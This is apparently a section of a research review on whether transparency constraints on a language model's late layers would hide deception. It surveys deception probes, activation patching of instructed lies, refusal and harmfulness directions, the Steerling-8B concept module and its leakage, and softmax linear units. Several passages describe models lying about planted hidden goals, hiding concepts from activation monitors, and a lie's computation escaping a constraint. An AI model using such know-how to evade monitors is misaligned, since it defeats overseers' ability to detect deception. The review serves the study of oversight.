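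For one of the six measures, Kowalski and colleagues told each model to think about a concept only at a particular layer, and no model managed it. Relocation through training would not require this ability, because gradient descent would determine the layer. The same study found that models told to control their activations could sometimes hide a concept from activation monitors in simple tasks.

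These results don't show that a model can conceal a plan, because the prompt names the word and attention can copy it forward. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may simply tag the word as worth attending to. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that in earlier experiments on activation control, an observer could work out from the text alone what the model was supposed to control, so the model could have produced those results without access to its own internal states.

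### Deception probes at different depths

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct layer-by-layer evidence on deception. The study used six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including two DeepSeek versions trained for reasoning. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. The researchers then trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of argument apart, using the activations at the last token.

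Probe accuracy was near 50% (chance) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way up, and then declined slightly. In the 28-layer 7B model, that is around layer 19. Probes on the 1.5B models did no better than chance, those on the ordinary 7B and 14B models reached 70 to 80%, and the one on the 7B reasoning model passed 90%.

The model was instructed to lie, and the study did not test causation. The probes show where the two kinds of argument are easiest to tell apart, which may not be where the model determines what to write. They may also be detecting the instruction itself, or the difficulty of defending a wrong answer.

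Boxo and colleagues then repeatedly deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left, until the probes failed. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3B model and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. A constraint that blocks one direction would leave many others at the same layer, which is one reason to expect a model to re-encode the signal within that layer before moving it to another.

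#### Why the middle layers are often easier to read

The same pattern appears for properties unrelated to lying. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the activations from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

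To explain this, they measured how widely a layer spreads out its representations. If $Z$ is the matrix of token vectors at a layer and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, the measure is

$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

A layer's entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation in its representations, which means the layer has compressed its input. Models trained to predict the next token compress heavily in the middle layers. BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, changes much less from layer to layer. Image models trained to predict the next piece of a picture also compress in the middle, so Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training objective. They argue that the middle layers have dropped low-level noise but kept the meaning, while the last layer can become too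 specialised in predicting the next token.

Alain and Bengio's probes did best near the top of an image classifier, but they were predicting the same label the network was trained to output. A language model is trained to output the next token, so ordinary training doesn't push it to make "this is a lie" easy to read from the top layers.

#### How much is lost at the top

The final layer can retain most of the information that probes find in earlier layers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in nine models, reading them halfway through, three-quarters of the way through and at the final layer. Only one of twelve comparisons with the final layer showed a clear difference, a gain of 0.024 at the halfway point. A statement's truth is a different property from a model's dishonesty, but the result is evidence against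 assuming that late layers discard such information.

The exact layer where a signal peaks may not mean much either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of layer did.

### Does the best layer depend on the lie?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on several kinds of lies. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The "general probe" below is a linear probe that was trained on other examples of lying. The "fresh probe" was trained on half of the test set and scored on the other half.

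| Lie | What produces it | General probe, 20% depth | General probe, 66% depth | Fresh probe, 20% depth | Fresh probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | Instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | Fine-tuning, plus an instruction to keep the secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | A harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
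| Denying hazardous knowledge | A harmful context | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the lie, with deeper layers better for the first two and the earlier layer better for the two that involve harm. The second half of that conclusion looks doubtful. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe mostly ranks lies as *more* honest than true answers. Reversing its scores would give 0.69, which beats the 0.64 at the earlier layer. The fresh probes also did slightly better at the deeper layer on both harm tests. (They read the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive, so the comparison isn't exact.)

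It seems that the information was available at both depths, but that the direction that marks a lie in one setting can point the opposite way in another. An auditor using a single general probe could mistake this reversal for a signal that had disappeared or moved.

The harm tests are also the closest of the four to unprompted deception. The model misreports what it knows without being told to lie, presumably because of its safety training. The general probe transferred worst to these cases.

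#### Recognising a lie and telling one

A probe can score well at detecting deception without showing where a model decides to lie. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe on layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsification by AI agents working under pressure, with an AUROC of 0.979. But the agents in this test were Gemini models, and GLM was processing a replay of their actions. The result shows that layer 27 can represent falsification in a transcript, including another model's. The probe was also much less useful when false alarms had to be rare, catching 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

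A harder test in *Telling FIBS* avoids this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Training had planted the goal in only one of them, so the same denial is a lie only when that model gives it. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The text couldn't have given this away, so the probe must have picked up an internal difference between the models. The paper also reports that probes detect lies nobody planted for the experiment, which well-known open-weight models tell about politically sensitive topics under pressure.

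This is good evidence that planted deception leaves a readable trace, but it doesn't show which layers contain it, because the probe was a small transformer that combined six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

### Patching an instructed lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) ran a causal test, which most later probe studies lack. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers, whether simple statements were true or false. On statements about science, the model was right 96% of the time when told to be honest and 4% when told to lie. To be wrong that consistently, it had to work out the correct answer and then reverse it.

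Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads during honest runs to predict whether a statement was true, then tested them on runs in which the model lied. Before about layer 23, many of the probes still worked, some with 90% accuracy. After that, many had accuracy as low as 10%. Accuracy so far below chance means that the probes' outputs still correlate with something, apparently the answer the model is about to give. The researchers suggest that the model estimates the truth first and negates it around layers 19 to 23.

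To test this, they copied the outputs of attention heads from an honest run into a lying run, five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. They then found 46 heads in those layers that mattered, 0.9% of all heads in the model. Patching only these heads gave 83% correct answers on the full set of science statements, compared with 64% when they patched every head in the five layers. The other heads may partly counteract the honest answer.

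Campbell and colleagues chose the 46 heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts. On five other topics, the lying model with the same patch answered 40% to 72% of the statements correctly. Patching in the other direction made the honest model give mostly wrong answers about science.

This puts an important step between 24% and 29% of the model's depth, far below the two-thirds mark where Boxo and colleagues' probes did best. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the layer where a lie is easiest to detect can be well above the layer where an intervention can stop it.

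It is less clear what those heads do. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the patch may have stopped the instruction to lie from reaching the answer. In that case, layers 19 to 23 deliver the instruction and some other component reverses the answer. The lie is also very simple, since the model only has to swap "True" and "False".

### Harmfulness and refusal

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's internal sign of harm is separate from its decision to refuse. In this study, the two differ more by position in the text than by layer.

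Chat models may stop refusing a request if someone deletes the formatting tokens that come after it. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They looked at two unusual groups, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled those for other accepted requests by the end of the prompt.

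Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these activations. They report that the two are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request can make the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly changes its response.

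Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal fairly high. An auditor who looked only at the end of the prompt could conclude that the model had not detected the harm, even though the harmfulness signal was readable a few tokens earlier.

The positions also limit how deep in the network the harm signal can form. Attention at any layer can only read what lower layers have written at earlier tokens. If the refusal depends on an assessment made at the end of the request, that assessment must form before the final layer, because no later layer exists to read what the final layer writes there.

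A weak harm signal can mean that a model has failed to recognise harm, not that it is hiding something. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the harm reading inside Gemma-4-31B fell when a request was worded more softly but had the same intent. Most of the requests that the model answered had low readings. If such a reading drops after training under a transparency constraint, an auditor would have to check whether the model had become worse at recognising harm before suspecting that the signal had moved to other layers.

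### What an auditor would find in the late layers

In an unconstrained model, reading only the late layers would probably still reveal many signals of deception and harm. Boxo and colleagues' probes lost only a little accuracy after their peak, truth probes worked about as well at the final layer, and instructed thoughts peaked at 90% depth in Gemma 3 27B. This is roughly what one would expect, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Gurnee and colleagues' readout of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost its most revealing words only in the final few layers, which suggests that those layers are the riskiest place to look.

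But a constraint on late layers can cover a trace of a lie without covering the steps that produce it. In the Llama-2 experiment, a constraint on the whole second half of the network would start at layer 41, eighteen layers above the heads whose replacement made the model honest. The computation behind that lie would already be outside the constraint, so an early deception signal in a constrained model is weak evidence that anything moved. Any comparison with the model before training should use closely matched prompts, because prompts affect probes much more than the choice of layer does.

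It is uncertain how far this extends beyond instructed lies. When the prompt contains an instruction to lie, attention can pick it up at almost any layer, and the model doesn't have to work out whether lying would be useful. A model that lies unprompted has to work that out from other facts, such as its goal and whether anyone could check. Because of these extra steps, the decision might happen in later layers, where a late constraint is more likely to cover it. This is a guess based on how the layers work, and none of these studies tested it by patching the model layer by layer for planted goals or unprompted lies.

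Suitable prompts for such a test exist. Hollinsworth and colleagues judge what a model believes partly by whether it gives the true answer once a particular pressure is removed from the prompt. This provides the pairs that activation patching needs: two prompts that differ only in that pressure, one producing the lie and the other the truth, with no instruction to lie in either.

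## Steerling-8B: a readable last stage on an unconstrained network

Steerling-8B is probably the closest thing to a working language model with a transparency constraint only at the end. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026, with eight billion parameters and 32 transformer layers, all of them free layers. After the last layer, a *concept module* rewrites the model's final state as a sum of labelled and unlabelled parts, and the output layer turns that sum into token scores. The measurements described here come from Guide Labs itself, mostly from its 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

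### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020, for classification. The network first predicts a set of human concepts $c$ from the input $x$, and then predicts the answer $y$ from those concepts alone:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

A bird classifier, for example, might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use them to identify the species. Training requires correct labels for both the concepts and the species. If the second step is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of concepts that a person can read.

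A fixed list of concepts can't describe everything in a picture or a text. Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and colleagues therefore added a second, unlabeled channel that picks up whatever the first one misses when they extended the design to generative models in 2024.

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues described a problem with such models called *leakage*, in which a labelled unit carries information that its label doesn't describe. Guide Labs gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose its activation is 0.9 for a passage about a male athlete and 0.8 for one about a female athlete. Both values mean "sports is present", but the next stage can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". An auditor would correctly calculate how much the unit raised the score for "he" but would wrongly attribute the increase to sports. Leakage is a kind of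 re-encoding, since the information stays at the constrained stage in a form that the label doesn't reveal.

### Splitting the final state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in masked positions over several steps, in blocks of 64 tokens, where most language models write strictly from left to right. At each position, the 32 layers produce a final state $h$ of 4,096 numbers, and two small networks read it. One calculates an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 *known* concepts, which have labels. The other calculates an activation $u_j$ for each of 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which don't. Every concept also has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the module adds these up in proportion to the activations:

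$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The part of $h$ that these sums miss is the residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. (This is different from the residual stream, which runs through the whole network.) The output layer receives all three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The output layer is linear, so the score (or logit) of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

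$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

Here $W_y$ is the output layer's list of weights for that token. The first two terms split further into one term per concept. If a concept's vector would add 0.8 to the score for "diversify" at full strength, and its activation is 0.5, it contributes 0.4. The final version of the model keeps only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones. Each score is therefore the exact sum of at most 160 concept terms and a residual. (The sparsity applies only to this list, whereas some other designs apply it inside the layers.)

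The decomposition is exact only because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. This makes $\bar{h}$ equal to $h$, so the output layer of the finished model receives the same vector it would receive without the module. The three terms would still add up to the right score if someone replaced every concept vector with a random one. Guide Labs acknowledges that a large residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

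The same definition also means that a user who wants to suppress a concept must delete its term and keep the residual fixed, because recalculating the residual would restore the deleted part. So the split is informative only if the residual is small and the labels are accurate, and both depend on training.

### How training gives the labels meaning

The labels come from Atlas, Guide Labs' automated annotation system. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the system then clustered about 14 million distinct tags into the concept list. A smaller model used that list to label the training text, about 11 billion passages. Guide Labs also tested the names with human annotators, who saw only the words typical of each concept. Across 100 concepts, the annotators found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the Atlas names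 at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50. The names seem to describe topics in text well, at least for concepts that people recognise.

Training then combines four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The first is the usual masked-token prediction loss, computed from $\bar{h}$. Guide Labs gave each of the other three a weight of 1 in pretraining.

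The *concept loss* compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label marks a concept as present somewhere in a passage but doesn't identify the token. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$. Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give a probability of 0.75.

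The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of $h$ that the correct known concepts leave out. If $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the sum of the vectors for the correct labels, the loss is the average of $\lVert \hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}) \rVert^2$. The *independence loss* penalises correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the two channels don't duplicate each other. It detects only linear relationships. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be $-1$, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

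Guide Labs added two further measures. The first, *residual dropout*, randomly removes residual values during training, which discourages the model from relying on them. The dropout rate was 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training, a shorter stage that followed.

*Teacher forcing* is the main protection against leakage. With some probability, training replaces the model's predictions for known concepts with the correct labels before they reach the output layer. A correct label only marks a concept as present or absent, so it can't encode extra information, such as an athlete's gender, in its decimal places. Koh and colleagues used correct labels at every training step. Guide Labs began that way but lowered the probability to 0.5 during pretraining and to zero by the end of mid-training, because the finished model has to work from its own predictions.

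The token-prediction and concept losses train both the module and the transformer beneath it, so the transformer's layers learn to produce a final state from which the labelled concepts are easy to predict. The reconstruction and independence losses, in their pretraining form, update only the part of the module that predicts unknown concepts.

### What a concept contribution of 0.876 means

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction goes through the module with a *concept contribution* score:

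$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|}$$

Steerling-8B's average score across predictions on held-out text was 0.851 after pretraining and 0.876 after mid-training. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a figure of over 84%.

The concept contribution counts known and unknown concepts together, so it can be larger than the share of the prediction that a person can understand. Suppose a token has a score of 5.0, with 2.0 from known concepts, 2.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The concept contribution is $(2.0 + 2.5)/5.0 = 0.90$, but known concepts supply only $2.0/5.0 = 0.40$. If the three parts were 0.2, 4.3 and 0.5, the contribution would still be 0.90, but known concepts would supply only 0.04. The average of 0.876 is therefore only an upper limit on the share that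 comes from known concepts.

The absolute values can also make the residual look less important than it is. If known concepts add 4.0, unknown concepts subtract 3.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the final score is 1.0. The residual's contribution equals half of that score, but the concept contribution, which is calculated from absolute values, is 0.94.

A more serious problem for audits is that the model's choice depends on differences between tokens, while the measure looks at one token at a time:

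| Token | Known | Unknown | Residual | Score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.90 |
| "no" | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 0.90 |

In this invented case, the concepts support both answers equally, and the residual alone makes "yes" more likely. A lie in answer to a yes-or-no question could pass through the residual this way while the contribution stays at 0.90.

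The technical report doesn't give the average share for known concepts alone. Anyone who can run the model should be able to calculate it easily, because the code release, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, has a notebook that splits each predicted token's score into known, unknown and residual parts.

#### Can people read the unknown concepts?

Some of the unknown share is probably readable too. Guide Labs labelled unknown concepts after training by looking at the tokens each one promotes most (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). One promoted British spellings, another covered words for "you" in six languages, and a third responded to broken Unicode characters. On a measure of how clearly a concept picks out related tokens, most known concepts scored around 0.35 to 0.45 and most unknown ones around 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups overlapped a lot. A language model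 rated both groups as similarly crisp.

That makes "unknown" a slightly inaccurate name. But these labels are guesses made after training, an approach Guide Labs criticises elsewhere, and no loss term trains the concepts to match them. The labels also describe only a concept's effect on the next token. If a concept promotes "yes", we can't tell from its top tokens whether the model uses it for honest answers, lies or both.

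### Dropping the residual

If the residual is a gap in the explanation, removing it is an obvious fix. Guide Labs started with a design that had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes small, medium and large models in which only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ reached the output layer. These models had almost the same average benchmark accuracy as models without a concept module.

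The later technical report reached a different result. Guide Labs trained two versions of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual and one without, on about 30 billion tokens. The version without it had a worse prediction loss throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, its accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the other version. Its concept contribution was 1.0, the maximum, because there was no residual to count. Guide Labs judged the drop in ability too large and kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

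The release announcement, however, reports that dropping the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because that test apparently removed the residual from a model already trained with it, and residual dropout had prepared the model for the removal. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that shows up in the prediction loss, because the model only has to rank a few answers correctly.

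The disagreement with the 2025 result is harder to explain. One possible cause is that the later design compresses the unknown concept vectors to save memory. There are many of these vectors, but they span at most 256 dimensions, while $h$ had 2,304 in the 1.5-billion-parameter test and has 4,096 in Steerling-8B. Without a residual, the known concepts would have to supply everything outside those 256 dimensions. In a separate test that kept the residual, the compression reduced concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80. The test without a residual used the compressed version, so it may overstate how much a less compressed module would lose without the residual.

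Either way, the comparison doesn't measure how much performance would be lost if every prediction had to be readable, because even the version with no residual could use the unknown concepts without restriction.

### The cost at larger scales

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning that a concept module slightly reduces performance, but the reduction doesn't grow with the model. They tested this on ordinary left-to-right models and on diffusion models, each with and without the module. For the left-to-right models, the lowest loss achievable with $C$ training operations fell roughly as $C^{-0.060}$ without the module and $C^{-0.070}$ with it. For the diffusion models, the exponents were $-0.053$ without the module and $-0.072$ with it.

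The results support the claim that the module's penalty doesn't grow over the range tested. Taken literally, they also imply that models with the module improve faster with scale, but Guide Labs doesn't claim this, because the concept list has a fixed size and burdens small models most. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

That range ends well short of Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much training compute as the largest fitted run. A curve fitted to the small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual loss of 2.72, while a simpler extrapolation predicted 2.25. But the full-size comparison is with other companies' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacks the module. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged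 57.8 with 2 to 16 times the compute. Their training data also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the module.

Concept contribution rose with compute in the small models, so Guide Labs expected 0.919 at full size, but the actual figure was 0.876. The trend is encouraging for the module, but the figures combine named and unnamed concepts at every size and don't measure which part of the network computed the model's decisions.

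### Measuring leakage

The most informative evidence on leakage comes from an experiment that phased out teacher forcing, the protection against it. Guide Labs trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed only in this respect: one kept using correct labels half the time, while the other gradually stopped using them. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens promoted by each known concept matched the concept's name. The rating rose to about 3.7 for the model that kept using correct labels but stalled near 2.6 for the other.

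The two models predicted text equally well, so a developer who watched only performance would not have noticed that the names fit worse in the second model. In Steerling-8B itself, Guide Labs did not phase out teacher forcing until mid-training, and the rating held at 3.77. It may be enough to use teacher forcing until the meanings are established and then remove it.

The rating is only indirect evidence of leakage because it tests a concept's *vector*, while leakage can happen in its *activation*. The "sports" unit could promote sports words and get a perfect rating while the difference between activations of 0.8 and 0.9 still encoded gender.

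During pretraining, the independence loss between the known and unknown channels stayed low for about two-thirds of the run and then rose sharply, as teacher forcing declined and the training text became more heavily masked. Guide Labs concluded that the two channels had begun to encode overlapping information. Concept contribution was rising during the same period, so the contribution score can improve while the channels become less separate. Mid-training reduced the independence loss from 1.907 to 1.546.

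Ismail and colleagues tried a different check in 2025. They trained probes to detect the same concepts in the concept channel and in what remained, and the probes on the concept channel did better at every model size. This shows that the channel contains useful information, but not that the rest lacks it. If the probes scored 0.95 on the channel and 0.85 on the rest, for example, the concept would still be easy to detect outside the channel.

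A direct test for leakage would check whether the known activations can be used to predict something the correct labels don't determine, such as the athlete's gender. None of the technical report's four interpretability metrics does this, so the amount of leakage in Steerling-8B is still unclear.

### What the module reveals about the layers beneath

The module calculates every activation from $h$ alone, so two different computations that end in the same $h$ get identical explanations. In the earlier four-layer example, an honest "yes" and a dishonest "yes" could look the same at the top because the decision to lie happened in layer 2 and only the answer remained. A concept module added above layer 4 would show which concepts raised the score for "yes", but it wouldn't recover that decision.

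A real network's final state usually contains more than the answer, so the module might pick up a trace of the decision. But that trace would appear among the known concepts only if there were a suitable label for it.

Guide Labs' own example shows the level at which the explanations work. A user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warns about risk and recommends diversifying. The concepts that contribute most to the highlighted part of the answer are risk and danger (0.017) and investing (0.011). Concepts for speculative trading, small numbers and addressing the reader as "you" contribute less.

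This is a sensible list of topics and features of the wording, but it doesn't show how the model concluded that the plan was a bad idea, or whether it was trying to help. A model that was trying to sell the user something else might well produce a similar list.

Guide Labs found a comparable result in PRISM, a separate family of models with a readable output layer on an unchanged transformer. PRISM breaks each score into learned patterns that correspond to groups of training examples. A little over half of those patterns dealt with word forms and grammar. The breakdown helps explain why the model produced a particular word, but it also suggests that much of what is readable at the last stage concerns wording.

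The labels limit what Steerling-8B could reveal about deception. Atlas assigns concepts from the text of a passage, in four categories: content, tone, demographics and "alignment". A good lie reads like an honest statement, so an annotator with only the passage would often have no reason to label it a lie. A known concept for deception would probably respond more reliably to text *about* lying than to the model's own lies. This is a guess, but the same difference between recognising a lie and telling one complicated the probe results.

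#### Do the lower layers use the concept vectors?

The steering experiments offer some indirect evidence. To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs added that concept's vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and every layer above it. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strong the steering. Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of such additions during training. Another possibility is that the lower layers represent those concepts differently and convert them into the module's vectors only near the end.

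Mid-training then included four short phases that rewarded the model for responding to added vectors. The score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.072 to 1.247 on a scale from 0 to 2. This training makes the model easier to control, but the higher score is weak evidence about how the lower layers worked before, since the training taught them the response that the test measures.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Steerling-8B's output layer is linear, so the module's sums avoid this problem, but the 32 layers below are nonlinear, so a vector that represents "risk" at the top might not have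 the same effect at layer 10.

#### The case for a targeted guarantee

The technical report states this limit clearly. It describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head", and does not claim that people can understand the entire model. Guide Labs is less careful in an essay edited in March 2026, where it calls Steerling-8B "fully transparent by design".

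The argument for the narrower guarantee is fairly good. Unlike the findings of a probe, the concept terms are certain to be part of the calculation that produces each score. Explanations found after training can also be unstable. Sparse autoencoders, which split a trained model's activations into features, find different features when the random seed changes, and two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside. Guide Labs fixes the list of known concepts before training, so at least those names stay the same from one run to the next.

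A readable last stage is enough for some practical purposes. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful output, such as instructions for explosives, to the concepts behind it and then suppressing them. If the aim is to stop the model from writing about explosives, it may not matter which layer first computed those concepts.

This matters much more for deception, because suppressing a concept in the module changes the scores for that token but not the underlying computation. If that computation is already producing a deceptive answer, the model could still mislead the user in different words.

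### Would this training push computation earlier?

Ismail and colleagues considered a related worry, that larger networks have "more capacity to route around bottlenecks". They checked how well the module detected concepts, how selectively each concept promoted tokens and how cleanly the channels separated, and none of these got worse with size. But they ran all these checks at the module, so the results can't show whether any computation moved between the layers below it. The technical report doesn't include a test for relocation either.

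The losses put little pressure on the model to move computation to other layers. They reward a final state that contains the labelled concepts, and they never penalise a layer for computing something without a label. Unlabelled information can go into the unknown concepts with almost no penalty, as long as it doesn't correlate with the known ones, and some can go into the residual. If a decision in layer 30 has no label, the easiest outcome is for it to stay there and for its result to pass through the unknown concepts or the residual. A penalty on a deception probe, by contrast, would push the model to make the signal disappear.

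Joint training might instead make the lower layers easier to read, because predicting tens of thousands of concepts at the top could encourage those layers to represent the same concepts. Alain and Bengio suggested a similar effect in image classifiers. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens in Steerling-8B.

The models needed for a first test may already exist. For each size in the 2025 experiments, Ismail and colleagues trained the same transformer with and without a concept module, on the same data. Someone could run the family-story test on both models in a pair, provided both can do the task, and compare the layers at which patching changes the answer. An earlier layer in the model with the module would be the first direct sign that a readable last stage moves computation into earlier layers. If the layers matched, that would be some evidence that this kind of constraint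 doesn't change where the computation happens, though a stronger constraint still might.

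## Networks built to be sparse: softmax linear units and weight-sparse transformers

Steerling-8B has its transparency constraint in one place, above 32 free layers. Other researchers have put a constraint at every depth, either on one component of each layer or on nearly all the weights. These designs have no entirely free layers, so they can't directly test relocation. But a constraint on one component leaves the rest of the layer free. If computation moves from the MLP in layer 12 to the attention block in the same layer, it has left the readable component but stayed at the same depth, so it doesn't count as relocation.

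### Superposition

In ordinary language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the *superposition* hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

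For example, two neurons can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along the second direction gives −0.5 when it should give 0. The network can fix this by treating negative values as zero. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5 when it should be 1, and that error is harder to fix. Overlap therefore works well when features rarely occur together.

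### Softmax linear units

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU in their MLPs. It is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and treats each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. They call the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of that length. Because a feature spread over many neurons shrinks much more than one with its own neuron, training favors giving features their own neurons.

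A model that used SoLU alone performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the average and rescales the values to a standard spread. With this step, SoLU models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They had one or two minutes per neuron to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of only about five neurons out of 60.

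A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two. Elhage and colleagues report no score for SoLU without the LayerNorm, only an early impression that it made neurons much more interpretable. They later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several others when it is weakly active.

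#### What the LayerNorm lets through

LayerNorm can undo SoLU's shrinking of activations. SoLU turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm turns that back into (1, −1, 1, −1), ignoring any learned scale. Elhage and colleagues read the neurons before LayerNorm, but the rest of the network uses the values after it. They therefore suspected that LayerNorm let the network "smuggle" spread-out features through as small activations.

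Their measurements only partly support this. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the weak activations included many more unrelated examples. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. The team had a similar impression of other neurons.

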